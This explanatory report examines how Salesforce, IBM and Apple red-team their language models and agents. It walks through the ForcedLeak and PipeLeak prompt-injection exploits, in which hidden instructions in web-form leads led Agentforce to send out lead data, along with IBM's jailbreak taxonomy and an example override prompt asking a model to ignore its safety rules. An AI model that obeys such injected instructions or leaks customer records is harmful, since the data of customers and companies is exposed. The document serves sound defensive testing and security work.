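Participants judged whether their own attacks had succeeded. Salesforce used their reports to calculate attack success rates and run a live leaderboard. It gave prizes for the most successes, which gave participants a reason to count doubtful cases as successes. Salesforce later reviewed the data using human reviewers, simple rules and language models as judges, and calculated success and refusal rates for categories such as privacy, bias and toxicity. It has not published those rates, so readers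 cannot tell how well xGen resisted the attacks.

The analysts looked at whether an attack's success depended on its length, its language, the number of turns or a changed system prompt. They also checked for false refusals and for "circular refusals", in which the model declines or gives a mild warning and then answers anyway, much as early versions of Llama 2 did.

Salesforce ran the prompts through the toxicity and prompt injection detectors in its Trust Layer, the set of safeguards around the models in its products, to see which prompts they would flag. It also used the data to train several xGen models to be safer and to improve the injection detector. The exercise led to new research on prompt leakage, in which a model reveals its hidden instructions. The main practical lesson was to have the analysis software ready beforehand, because a model in training may change before people finish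 sorting thousands of prompts by hand.

This test covered only the model. Salesforce lists testing a full system with guardrails, and agents with tools, as future work. A participant who tried to extract customer data could therefore learn whether the model had memorised any or would repeat data from the conversation, but not whether an agent would fetch it from a CRM database.

### How fuzzai works

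In 2024, Salesforce used direct prompt injection to test the first version of Copilot, with its guardrails. The testers tried to get offensive, irrelevant or incorrect answers. They wanted to vary known attacks automatically without changing their meaning. One of them specialised in fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs into software to find bugs, and the team built a similar tool for language models called fuzzai.

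Randomly changing the letters in a prompt would mostly produce nonsense, so fuzzai has language models do the rewriting. Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary* describes the parts of a test, which work together roughly as follows:

1. The tester supplies starting prompts, which may be known attacks or requests that suit a particular product.
2. Components called mutators rewrite them. One might paraphrase an attack, and another might turn harmless text into toxic text.
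3. Validators check the rewritten prompts. The mutator's model may refuse the job, or may carry out the request in the text instead of rewriting it. Without this check, testers could end up sending the target useless prompts and counting its harmless answers as successful defences.
4. The program sends the usable prompts to the target, which can be a model or a product.
5. A judge classifies each answer, using labels that each team can define for itself.
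6. The program saves the conversations, labels and errors, and an analysis module calculates the results.

For example, a tester might start with a request for a list of likely buyers, have one mutator add a biased assumption and another change the wording, and use a judge that looks for bias. The parts also work separately, so mutators and validators can produce training data, and judges can label existing conversations.

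In the published design, fuzzai's mutators don't receive the target's answers, so it is less adaptive than GOAT or Amazon's FLIRT. It would be good at testing whether a known trick still works in different words, but probably worse at gradually getting past a model's safeguards over a long conversation. Salesforce said it wanted to add more attack strategies and have a red-teaming agent choose among them.

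By late 2024, this testing had produced nearly 60 findings in eight Salesforce technologies. The targets included Einstein Copilot, Agentforce for Developers, an AI sales representative and xGen-Sales. The product teams triaged all the findings, but Salesforce does not say how serious they were, how many it fixed or how many attempts it took to find them. It also does not give an attack success rate for Copilot.

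Salesforce gives more figures for a model that detects prompt injections. It used fuzzai to generate training data for the detector and then to test it. After several rounds, recall (the share of attacks the detector catches) improved by 27% and balanced accuracy by 15%, while the false positive rate fell to a third of its previous value. Salesforce doesn't give the starting values. If the old detector caught 60% of attacks, a 27% improvement could mean that the new one catches 76% or 87%, depending on whether Salesforce means per cent or percentage points. If the test prompts came from the same mutators as the training data, the detector might also do worse against attacks in a different style.

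Salesforce used the tool to check image guardrails automatically, so employees did not have to look at the unsafe images.

Salesforce calls fuzzai an "internal-only" library. Outsiders can read about how it works but cannot use it to repeat Salesforce's tests. Anyone can run PyRIT, a similar toolkit that Microsoft released about two months after work on fuzzai began to take shape.

### CRMArena-Pro and confidential data

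Salesforce's researchers did publish the data and code for CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for CRM agents. It tests how agents with access to a database decide what to withhold, which the xGen hackathon could not test. It is not a red-team exercise, because nobody disguises or adapts the requests.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in two Salesforce systems filled with invented records. One system represents a company that sells to businesses and has 29,101 records, while the other represents a company that sells to consumers and has 54,569. The agents can search these records and answer simulated users. For each company, the benchmark has 100 queries for each of 19 business tasks, plus 240 queries that an agent should refuse.

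The 240 queries cover three kinds of confidential information: another customer's details, such as a phone number or an order; internal figures; and company knowledge that outsiders should not see, such as unpublished pricing strategies. GPT-4o judged whether the agent clearly refused or indicated that the information was confidential.

With the standard system prompt, all nine models almost never declined requests for sensitive information. In single-message tests with the business-to-business company, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest refusal rate, at 2.1%, and several models declined one query out of 240 (0.4%). The researchers then added explicit instructions to decline these requests. The table shows some of the results, with task completion averaged over two customer-facing tasks.

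| Model | Refusals, standard prompt | Refusals, added instructions | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% / 33.1% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 13.2% / 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% / 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% / 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% / 22.5% |

The instructions helped most models, but the models still failed to refuse many requests. The instructions generally worked less well in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell from 62.9% to 47.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent's attention may shift to keeping the conversation going and finishing the task.

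The paper also concludes that improving confidentiality reduces task completion. The evidence for this is mixed, and the effect seems to depend heavily on the model. In the single-message tests, task completion changed by 0.6 percentage points or less for six of the nine models. The largest drop was in longer conversations, where Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 26.1% to 15.1%, but Llama 4 Maverick improved from 22.0% to 28.1%.

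The agents may have leaked data less often than a refusal rate near zero suggests. They failed at most of their ordinary tasks, so they may also have failed to find some of the confidential information, and a wrong answer would still count against them if they didn't refuse. The test does show that the models rarely recognised that they should withhold something unless instructed to. It is safer to give the agent access only to records that the person asking may see, because a failure to refuse then does much less harm.

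These results are for models from 2025 and earlier. The abstract of the journal version of *CRMArena-Pro* (2026) still reports near-zero confidentiality awareness, but there appear to be no published confidentiality scores for newer models, so it would be wrong to assume that current models do equally badly.

One part of *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, gives a support agent files that contain both shareable and protected information. In one task, the agent receives a request, presented as coming from a regulator, for the "full package". The agent should filter out the protected fields, and the test checks whether it disclosed them. This is closer to what a company needs to know than a refusal rate, but this part of the benchmark has only four tasks.

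### ForcedLeak

In CRMArena-Pro, the person asking for confidential data talks to the agent, unlike the attacker in ForcedLeak, a vulnerability that the security company Noma found in Agentforce.

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and the details became public in September, according to The Hacker News (2025). It had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns enquiries from a website into sales leads in the CRM system. The attack worked like this:

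1. An outsider submitted an enquiry with hidden instructions in the description field.
2. An employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead.
3. The agent followed the hidden instructions as well as the employee's request and looked up sensitive information about leads.
4. It included the data in a request for an image, which sent the data to a server the attacker controlled.

Salesforce already restricted which domains the system could send such requests to, but one of the allowed domains had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The attack therefore depended on both a conventional security mistake and the agent's inability to tell data from instructions.

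Salesforce regained control of the domain. Since 8 September 2025, it has also enforced a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce and its Einstein AI services, and administrators must add any outside domains their agents need, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. The news site Salesforce Ben reports that Noma also advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions. A hostile enquiry can sit in the database until somebody asks the agent about it.

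The fix is meant to limit the damage after an injection has succeeded, and Salesforce describes it as a form of "defense-in-depth". This is reasonable, since even the models that did best in Meta's tests sometimes followed injected instructions. With the fix in place, an agent may still obey the attacker but fail to send the data.

PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains how Agentforce's chat window handles untrusted links. Before showing an answer, the software replaces any untrusted address with a placeholder, including those inside images and formatting code, so the browser has nothing to load and the user has no malicious link to click. PromptArmor, which sells assessments of AI products, points out that this covers only one way of getting data out. An agent that can use tools needs other controls, such as human approval.

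Salesforce's setting for detecting prompt injections was still in beta when PromptArmor wrote its analysis. PromptArmor also says Salesforce appears to train AI on customer data when the setting is on, which could discourage some companies from using it.

### Would the published tests have found ForcedLeak?

Salesforce's published tests probably don't show whether a CRM agent would obey instructions inside a record. In the tests on the first Copilot, the attacks came from the user. The xGen participants attacked a chat model, and the bug bounty and the vendor's work on Agentforce for Developers mostly concerned bias, toxicity and similar problems. CRMArena-Pro has a suitable database for such a test, but its queries come openly from the user, and an agent that refuses them might still obey instructions in a record.

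fuzzai could have done part of the work. Its mutators could have produced many versions of a hidden instruction, but testers would also have had to submit them through the web form, have somebody ask the agent about the resulting lead, and watch where the data went. A judge that read only the agent's answer might have missed the theft. A simple rule that checked for requests to unfamiliar servers would have been more useful.

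Even this test could have missed ForcedLeak. If the testers had tried to send data to their own server, the existing restrictions might have blocked it, and they would have recorded a failed attack. Finding the flaw also required checking who owned the domains on the permitted list. Conventional security testers do this routinely, but people who write hostile prompts might easily overlook it.

Salesforce understood part of the problem before Noma's report. Its post on fuzzai says that some privacy risks may appear only when an agent calls a function to retrieve information from a database, so the company was looking into sandboxes where agents could work with artificial data and with each other. Salesforce may have run such tests without publishing them, but if so, they did not lead it to close this route before Noma found it.

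### PipeLeak and Agentforce security in 2026

In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed another attack on Agentforce that started with a public form, and a similar one on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026). The Agentforce attack, called PipeLeak, got the agent to send information about leads by email, as CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains. The earlier fix did not stop PipeLeak because the data could leave by email instead of through an untrusted web address.

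Salesforce patched this flaw too. According to Claw Times, which relays other outlets' reporting, the company said its agents now ask for human confirmation by default before email actions. This should help if the employee reads the message and notices the wrong recipient, but it will help less if people get used to approving dozens of routine emails a day. A test with real employees could measure how often they catch a hostile message, which would be better evidence about the product's safety than another test of the model.

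Salesforce's other material from 2026 is mainly about monitoring and responding to attacks. The conference talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) described a system that watches what agents do without reading customers' prompts. It reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. Security staff can investigate that many, but the number does not show how many attacks the system misses. Salesforce could find out by hiding simulated attacks such as PipeLeak in the normal traffic.

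Companies that use Agentforce can also run their own tests. Gen Agent Trust Hub's security audit *testing-agentforce* (2026) reports that one publicly available set of instructions for automated testing includes hostile prompts as safety checks.

Salesforce also uses Agentforce to sort the vulnerability reports that customers send in. McCracken and Devgon say in *Scaling Trust* that reports rose by 30% in a year and that the security team handled the increase without hiring more people. Devgon had earlier won the internal bug bounty on Agentforce for Developers. Because the reports come from outside the company and could contain hidden instructions, Salesforce also needs to test how the agent handles them.

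## How does IBM test Granite, and how does it classify attacks?

Granite is IBM's family of open-weight language models, aimed mainly at businesses. IBM supplies its guardrail, Granite Guardian, separately, so customers can leave it out. IBM has published a classification of attacks, along with software that turns it into tests. It has published much less about how well its own models resist attacks, apart from a claim that jailbreaks succeed 0.03% of the time.

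### What IBM says it does to Granite

According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, Granite language models undergo single-shot red teaming, in which each attack is one message, and adaptive multi-turn red teaming. The testers use ARES, an open-source tool from IBM Research. IBM doesn't say in that document how many attacks they made or how many succeeded. Outside partners have also red-teamed for IBM, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*.

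IBM trained Granite Guardian partly on synthetic data from red-team exercises on older Granite models, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. For the language models, IBM says it follows a safety policy and a risk taxonomy. It also used other companies' models, such as Mixtral, to generate training examples, some meant to teach harmlessness, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a record of IBM's answers to a survey on openness.

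IBM's model reports make general claims about safety and give some benchmark scores. IBM's *Granite 3.0 Language Models* (2024) claims "strong safety performance", and in its launch announcement IBM (2024) claimed industry-leading robustness on AttaQ, a public set of hostile questions. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* gives these scores for three sizes of model:

| Benchmark | 3B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
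| SALAD-Bench | 93.95 | 95.80 | 96.41 |
| AttaQ | 81.88 | 81.19 | 85.76 |
| Tulu 3 safety average | 66.84 | 75.57 | 78.19 |

Larger models mostly did better. The Tulu 3 figure averages several safety tests, and IBM doesn't break it down, so readers can't tell whether the smallest model lost points by complying with jailbreaks or by refusing harmless requests.

IBM released its newest models, Granite 4.2, on 25 August 2026. IBM's model card, *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026), reports scores for coding, tool use, reasoning and long documents, but none for safety. It mentions a late phase of training that tunes safety along with helpfulness. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* says IBM also plans to use software from the company Hirundo to make the models "unlearn" undesirable outputs without full retraining.

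The missing scores matter more for this version because IBM built it for agents. The card includes steps for connecting Granite to OpenCode, the coding agent Meta used to test Muse Spark 1.1 against hidden instructions. A business that follows those steps has no comparable test result for Granite.

California's SB 53 probably doesn't require IBM to publish one. IBM told Stanford that it trained Granite 3.0 8B with about 5.7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the law's threshold. For the 30B version of Granite 4.1, the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token of training text) gives about 3% of the threshold.

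Soule and Bergmann say in *IBM Granite 4.0* that Granite 4.0 models were the first open models certified under ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. IBM also signs the model files cryptographically, so customers can check that nobody has tampered with them. Both measures are useful, but a model that has them can still be easy to jailbreak.

### The Attack Atlas

Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Atlas*, a paper mostly by IBM researchers, classify attacks by the form of the prompt. They deliberately ignore who or what wrote it and what harm it is meant to cause. The taxonomy covers attacks that consist of a single message and has five main classes:

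- Direct instructions ask openly for something the model should refuse.
- Encoded interactions disguise the request. The attacker might misspell words, split the request into harmless-looking pieces, use Morse code or an uncommon dialect, or ask for the answer as a data file.
- Social hacking uses the kinds of manipulation that might work on a person, such as role-play, hypothetical situations and persuasive arguments. It also includes dictating how the answer should begin and telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions.
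- Context overload fills the prompt with other material, such as invented examples of a model complying, endless repetition or irrelevant details.
- Specialized tokens are strings of characters, often found by an algorithm, that make the model more likely to comply with the request they accompany.

An attacker can combine these, and the classes overlap. A very long role-play, for instance, can also overload the context.

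The same classes apply to jailbreaks and prompt injections, but the attacker needs different knowledge for each. Knowing the model's safeguards helps with a jailbreak, and knowing the task the developer gave the model helps with a direct injection. An indirect injection requires some knowledge of the outside sources the application reads. A direct injection becomes indirect if the attacker hides the same text on a web page.

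A shared vocabulary for attacks makes it easier to see what a test covered. According to the paper, AttaQ consists of direct instructions, so Granite's scores on it provide little evidence about the other four classes. Amazon's count of attack techniques would also be more informative if it were broken down by class.

### What practitioners get wrong

Rawat and colleagues think many testers start from the wrong list of attacks. Much of the research uses harmful requests from one public collection, AdvBench, often as few as 50. Rephrasing a request can make it more successful. Attackers also tailored many of the published prompts to particular models. If those prompts fail against a different model, its developer may wrongly conclude that it is secure.

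They also criticise how researchers count successes. Academic researchers may stop once one attack works, but a company should expect some attacks to work and needs to know how likely and how serious they are. A model that responds to a request for malware with useless code has technically been jailbroken, but the code endangers nobody. Judges that look for certain phrases can miss a harmful answer that starts with an apology, or count an irrelevant answer as a success because it contains no refusal.

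What counts as harmful also depends on the product. In the paper's example, an online shop's chatbot needs tests with toxic inputs, while a tool that summarises internal documents probably doesn't. The second part is doubtful, since Salesforce tests call summaries for harmful language.

Since nobody can test everything, Rawat and colleagues recommend prioritizing likely and severe attacks. They give low priority to attacks that require access to a model's internals and a lot of computing power, because real attackers prefer methods that need fewer resources. This advice is sensible for a company that uses a closed model through an API, but it fits Granite less well because anyone can download the weights and the smaller models don't need much hardware.

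IBM also can't easily see which attacks are common in practice. It told Stanford that it doesn't monitor or log what customers send to models on watsonx, its AI platform. Businesses with confidential data will welcome that, but it means IBM has to learn about real attacks in other ways, such as customer reports or bug bounties.

### Why attackers and defenders talk past each other

A red team usually wants to know whether an attack worked. A guardrail that checks prompts runs before the model answers, so its developers want it to block attacks whether or not they would have succeeded. If the red team hands over only the prompts that worked, the developers lack examples of failed attacks and of harmless requests that look similar. They may also not know which part of a successful prompt made it work.

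This can produce a guardrail that recognises particular examples of an attack rather than the attack itself. Many samples in one public dataset begin by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, so a classifier trained on them might learn to detect little besides that opening.

Rawat and colleagues tested five detectors on samples of 200 prompts from public datasets. The table shows the share of attacks that three of them caught.

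| Dataset | Class | Llama Guard 2 | Azure AI Content Safety | IBM's fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | Direct instructions | 98% | 1% | 92% |
| GCG | Specialized tokens | 84% | 0% | 99% |
| Jailbreak prompts | Social hacking | 3% | 79% | 82% |
| Gandalf | Social hacking | 26% | 87% | 94% |
| SAP | Social hacking | 81% | 1% | 99% |
| TAP | Social hacking | 78% | 2% | 94% |

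BERT, a small language model, had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on other prompts from the same datasets. On two datasets not used in its training, it caught 71% and 94% of the attacks. It also wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless prompts designed to look suspicious, while Llama Guard 2 and the Azure service flagged none.

The paper uses these results to argue for testing guardrails on many kinds of attack. The results also show a weakness in the taxonomy, because a guardrail can perform very differently on attacks in the same class. Of the four social hacking datasets in the table, Llama Guard 2 caught 3% of the attacks in one and 81% in another. A company could test one dataset from each class and still not discover that its guardrail misses most social hacking attacks. The classes help testers notice kinds of attack they have forgotten, but a good result on a few examples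 doesn't mean a guardrail will catch the rest of the class.

### From a description to a test

IBM later put the taxonomy into AI Atlas Nexus, a software library in which a program can look up the classes and find tests for them. IBM's *Risk to ARES Evaluation*, a worked example from November 2025, goes through the process:

1. The user enters a text. In the example, it tells the model to ignore all its safety rules and explain how to make explosives.
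2. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the text with the taxonomy and chooses two classes: social hacking and direct instructions. This is a good match, because the Attack Atlas treats an order to ignore the rules as social hacking, and the rest is an open request.
3. For each class, the library finds the corresponding ARES test and generates ten starting points for attacks.
4. For social hacking, ARES combines these with existing jailbreaks to make 30 prompts. For direct instructions, it sends ten plain requests.
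5. A keyword rule decides which of the target's answers count as successful attacks.

The target was Qwen2-0.5B, a tiny model from another developer. The social hacking attacks succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts (60%) and the direct requests in 2 of 10 (20%). Because there were only ten direct requests, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The example also uses the type of judge that Rawat and colleagues warn about. A model this small may well give confused answers that contain no refusal but wouldn't help anyone.

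These numbers matter little in a demonstration. A bigger problem is that the "use case" in the example is already an attack, so the language model only has to recognise it. A company would more likely describe its product, such as a customer-service assistant that reads emails. The example doesn't test whether the library can identify from such a description the risk that an attacker might hide instructions in an email.

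Even if an attack is classified correctly, the program might select an unsuitable test. Both tests in the example send prompts straight to a model, so they wouldn't cover an attack that arrives by email. The mapping from classes to tests is also fairly coarse. The Attack Atlas divides social hacking into seven main subtypes, including persuasion and historical settings, but the program selected one test for the whole class.

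The automatic mapping still gives a team without security specialists a reasonable first set of tests, and another team can see why the program chose those tests and rerun them.

### The AI Risk Atlas and Granite Guardian

IBM's similarly named AI Risk Atlas is a broader catalogue of what can go wrong with AI, while the Attack Atlas describes how someone might make it go wrong. If an attacker uses role-play to get a model to write a fraudulent letter, fraud is the harm and role-play is the method. Testers need both lists because the same method can serve many harmful purposes. Meta's Rainbow Teaming grid combines harms and methods.

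The names of the risk and attack taxonomies are easy to confuse. In its worked example, IBM describes the second step as risk identification with the "IBM AI Risk taxonomy", but the program loads the attack taxonomy.

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of the same name in versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The AI Risk Atlas informed its design. Guardian is a language model trained to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a text poses a particular risk, and it gives a confidence score. It can check prompts and answers for violence, profanity, sexual content, social bias and unethical behaviour. It can also check whether an answer is relevant and whether the retrieved documents support it, so it can catch errors that occur without an attack, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy.

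For the first round of training data, the researchers took 7,000 prompts from a public dataset and paired them with answers from three language models. Three people labelled each pair. In a second round, people labelled 1,000 examples that were difficult for an early version of Guardian, and the researchers added synthetic jailbreaks.

On public tests of harmful content, Guardian had an AUC of 0.871, which means it would give a randomly chosen harmful text a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 87% of the time. The customer sets the threshold for blocking a text, and a stricter threshold causes more false refusals.

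Jailbreaks seem to have been the hardest category to define. Annotator agreement was 0.73 for jailbreaking, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for the other categories of prompt. This may be partly because the list includes both methods of attack and types of harm. The annotators' guidelines give the example of an appeal to help save humanity by hacking into a computer, which uses manipulation and also asks for something unethical. The paper's own example is milder. A person asks, out of curiosity, about the rules people commonly follow when choosing passwords, which someone preparing a security course could also ask.

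This first version of Guardian checked for jailbreaks only in prompts. An attack spread over a long conversation might get past this check if each message looked innocent, although Guardian's other checks could still catch a harmful answer. IBM says version 4.1 also covers agents' workflows.

### The 0.03% jailbreak rate

In *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*, which announces a bug bounty, IBM Research reports that jailbreaks have a 0.03% success rate on HarmBench, a public framework for automated red teaming, when a Granite model runs with Guardian. The announcement doesn't identify the versions of Granite and Guardian, the attacks or the judge.

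A combined success rate for attacks on Granite and Guardian doesn't show how well Granite resists attacks alone. A combined rate of 0.03% could come from a model that fails on 3% of attacks and a filter that misses 1% of those, or from a model that fails on 30% and a filter that misses 0.1%. Customers who leave Guardian out, perhaps to save money or speed up answers, would face ten times as many successful attacks in the second case. IBM also doesn't give a false refusal rate for the combination.

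A rate that rounds to 0.03% requires nearly 3,000 attempts, even with only one success. Benchmarks of this kind normally list hundreds of harmful behaviours, not thousands, so IBM probably counted every attempt separately. Meta counts a behaviour as a success for the attacker if any of dozens of attempts works, which gives a higher figure. But IBM's rate would still be low under Meta's method. For example, if IBM made 25 attempts at each of 400 behaviours and three attempts succeeded, Meta's method would give at most 0.75%.

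The strength of the attacks therefore matters more. If they were mostly known prompts that didn't change in response to the defences, 0.03% means that Guardian is good at recognising known prompts. Meta's Rainbow Teaming experiment also gave a very low rate on existing prompts, but the rate rose sharply when the researchers searched for new ones.

IBM publishes Guardian's weights, which would give an adaptive attacker another advantage. The attacker could run a copy, rewrite a prompt until the copy accepted it, and only then send it to a company's chatbot. The company would see one attempt instead of hundreds. The attack could still fail because the chatbot's model might refuse the prompt or Guardian might catch the answer. But the attacker would have a much better chance than someone sending prompts from a public list.

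IBM says it does adaptive multi-turn red teaming, so it may already have the figures that would settle this. The bounty is a reasonable way to look for stronger attacks, since it invites outsiders to attack Granite with Guardian switched on.

There is little independent evidence. IBM says versions of Guardian hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which it calls the first independent measure of guardrails. The ranking is good evidence that Guardian detects harmful content well compared with its competitors, but it doesn't measure how long Granite and Guardian together can withstand a determined attacker. Researchers can study Granite without IBM's permission, and the red-teaming study *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) lists Granite 3.3 8B and Granite 4.0 H Tiny among the models in its experiments. No published outside test appears to reproduce the 0.03% figure.

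### Attacks that don't fit the taxonomy

The Attack Atlas describes attacks that people had reported by 2024. Rawat and colleagues expect the list to change and say it should eventually cover images and multi-turn conversations. Until then, some important attacks don't fit properly into it. In gradual escalation, each message may look acceptable on its own, so classifying messages one by one would miss the attack. GOAT's "opposite intent" technique also needs at least two turns.

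Attacks on agents are even harder to classify, because the wording of the prompt is only part of the attack. In ForcedLeak, the text hidden in Salesforce's web form would probably count as a direct instruction, the simplest class in the taxonomy, but the attack was serious because of what the agent could read and where it could send data. A useful taxonomy of attacks on agents would also have to include where the instruction enters, what the agent is allowed to do, and how data can leave.

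## What do Apple and other device makers disclose about on-device models?

Apple Intelligence, which Apple announced in June 2024, combines a small language model that runs on the user's iPhone, iPad or Mac with larger models on servers. The small model summarises emails, messages and notifications, so a stranger can feed it text just by sending the user a message.

Apple described its red teaming in some detail in 2024 and published results. Its later accounts contain much less, and the most informative tests since then have come from outsiders.

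### How a phone changes the test

A model has to be small to run on a phone, so Apple compressed the 2025 version of its on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to 2 (Apple, 2025). After compression, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.8 to 64.4, and its score for following instructions fell from 85.1 to 82.3. Apple gives no such comparison for safety, so readers can't tell whether compression also made the model easier to attack.

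The model's small size limits some kinds of harm. Apple says the model isn't designed to be a chatbot with general world knowledge. It would probably be little help to someone planning a serious attack. Indirect prompt injection is a bigger concern, because the victim is the phone's owner and the attacker only needs the model to follow a hidden instruction.

An attacker with an iPhone can try thousands of attacks in private, without an account that Apple could block. An attack that works there will probably work on other phones with the same version of the model. Apple's weights are better protected than Llama's, however. According to RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, users and apps apparently cannot read them directly, and every request has to go through the operating system and its filters.

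Apple also has less opportunity to notice an attack. Meta can monitor its chatbot for repeated attempts, but Apple says that even its servers never store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. This protects privacy, but Apple can't search old conversations for signs of misuse. It depends more on feedback from users and developers, and on researchers who report flaws. A fix may also have to wait for an operating system update, which some owners will install late or never.

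Besides the summaries, hostile text can come in through actions inside apps and through writing tools, which may be used on a document somebody else sent. Visual Intelligence can create a calendar event from a photo of a flyer. Apple says it tested this feature with flyers photographed in different settings and from different angles, but doesn't mention flyers with malicious instructions printed on them. Other companies' apps can also use the model and may give it web pages or PDFs. SecurityWeek notes that Apple Intelligence draws on the user's messages, photos and schedule, so an attack could reach personal information if a feature combined these with a stranger's text.

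### Apple's 2024 paper

Apple (2024) gives its fullest account of its red teaming in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a paper released that July. The paper covers the first on-device model and a larger server model.

Apple defines red teaming as trying to get responses from a model that violate Apple's safety policy, or harmful responses that no policy covers yet. The second part lets testers report problems nobody at Apple had anticipated. The results influence the policy, later tests and decisions about whether a feature is ready to ship.

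A manual test works roughly like this:

1. The tester receives a category of harm and one or more types of attack.
2. They write a message that uses the attack to try to get content from that category.
3. If the message fails, they can continue the conversation for a fixed number of turns.
4. They rate how harmful the final answer is, list the categories it falls into and say how confident they are in their ratings.

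The attacks include jailbreaks, prompt injections and persuasion. Testers also use language known to confuse models, such as slang, typos, emojis and switching between languages. Apple says it also uses automated red teaming, which can involve language models looking for gaps, but it doesn't describe a particular program. Apple can reuse the resulting prompts for training or evaluation.

Apple used internal and external testers. Participation was voluntary, with a strict limit on weekly hours and round-the-clock access to wellbeing support. The testers attacked individual features as well as the base models, using guidelines written for each feature. Apple doesn't disclose how many testers took part, how many attacks they attempted or what share succeeded.

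Apple's guidelines vary by feature. A feature that works as a tool may be more permissive, while one that generates content beyond what the user asked for may need tighter limits. For example, a proofreading tool has to handle a violent scene in a novel, but a summarization tool would fail if it added such a scene unprompted.

The numbers in the paper come from a separate evaluation with more than 1,000 hostile prompts. Human graders decided whether each answer violated Apple's policy on harmful content, sensitive topics or factual accuracy.

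| Apple model | Violations | Range for five competing models |
|---|---|---|
| On-device | 7.5% | 13.6% to 51.3% |
| Server | 6.3% | 22.6% to 47.5% |

The competitors were models from mid-2024 or earlier, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-4. With about 1,000 prompts, the margin of error for Apple's models is under two percentage points, so their lead on this test is clearly real. The difference between Apple's two models could be due to chance.

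The fairness of the test is harder to judge. Apple removed prompts that successive versions of its model consistently handled well, which should have made the test harder for Apple than for its competitors. But it judged every model by Apple's own policy, and more than 10% of its post-training data was hostile or related to safety and sensitive topics. It also ran safety evaluations throughout development, so its models had more opportunity to improve on this kind of prompt.

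Graders also compared the answers side by side. They preferred the on-device model's answer in 43% to 71% of cases, depending on the competitor, and the competitor's in 6% to 16%. The rest were ties. This suggests that Apple's low violation rates didn't come from useless refusals, but the comparison used only prompts about safety, and the paper doesn't give a false refusal rate for ordinary requests.

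Apple says it evaluated its post-trained models at full precision and without adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that specialise a model for one feature. The safety results appear to come from the same setup. Apple used a compressed model with adapters and guardrails on the phone, so protection there could be better or worse than those results suggest. Apple also evaluated finished summaries, and harmfulness was one of five things graders checked. But it reported only an overall rating, so a summary rated "poor" could have been harmful or just badly punctuated.

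Apple reports in a short passage on summaries that the on-device model tended to follow instructions or answer questions in the text it was supposed to summarise, while the server model didn't. This is the most useful finding about attacks on the product. Apple collected many such texts, had the server model summarise them correctly, and trained the summary adapter on the results.

This is a sensible fix, but Apple doesn't report how often the problem occurred before or after it. Training one adapter also wouldn't necessarily protect other features. Willison (2024), a software developer who read some of Apple's built-in instructions to its models shortly after the paper came out, thought they looked "pretty susceptible" to prompt injection. He based this on their wording and didn't measure how often attacks worked.

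### What Apple stopped publishing

Apple's 2025 technical report reduces the description of red teaming to one sentence, which says people tested the features for risks unique to each locale. Apple's June 2026 overview of its third generation of models has only part of a sentence on the subject.

| | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of red teaming | Yes | No | No |
| Types of attack | Several named | None described | None described |
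| Testers | Internal and external | Human, no further details | Human, with native speakers involved |
| Automated red teaming | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Violation rates | Yes | No | No |
| Prompt injection | Weakness and fix described | Named as a risk | Not mentioned |

Apple may well have continued the tests it stopped describing. In 2025 it still combined internal and external human evaluation with automatic grading and compared its models with other companies'. It published the comparisons on quality but not those on safety. In its 2026 overview, Apple says the latest models show "significant progress" in following its principles for responsible AI, but gives no figures to support this.

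Apple did add information about languages. By 2025 its models supported 16 of them, and it was training its guardrails on language-specific data. It expanded its test sets with machine translation and synthetic data, then had native speakers refine them. Their review improves on translation alone because a translated insult may be harmless, or an ordinary word may be a slur in one country. Llama 3's testers had found that mixing languages made attacks more successful, but Apple doesn't say whether its locale tests included mixed-language attacks.

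The 2025 report also describes a partial solution to slow model updates. When testers discover a new risk, Apple may add related terms to an overrides list until it can improve the model. A slur on the list might trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the phone from generating an emoji. Because the list relies on specific words, it doesn't catch harmful requests made in ordinary language.

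Apple's list of harms changed from 12 categories and 51 subcategories in 2024 to 6 categories and 58 subcategories in 2025. Without results for each category, readers can't tell from the reorganisation whether testing became broader.

### Apps that use Apple's model

In 2025 Apple introduced the Foundation Models framework, which lets other developers build the on-device model into their apps. The framework applies guardrails to the model's input and output, and Apple provides guidance on designing safe features.

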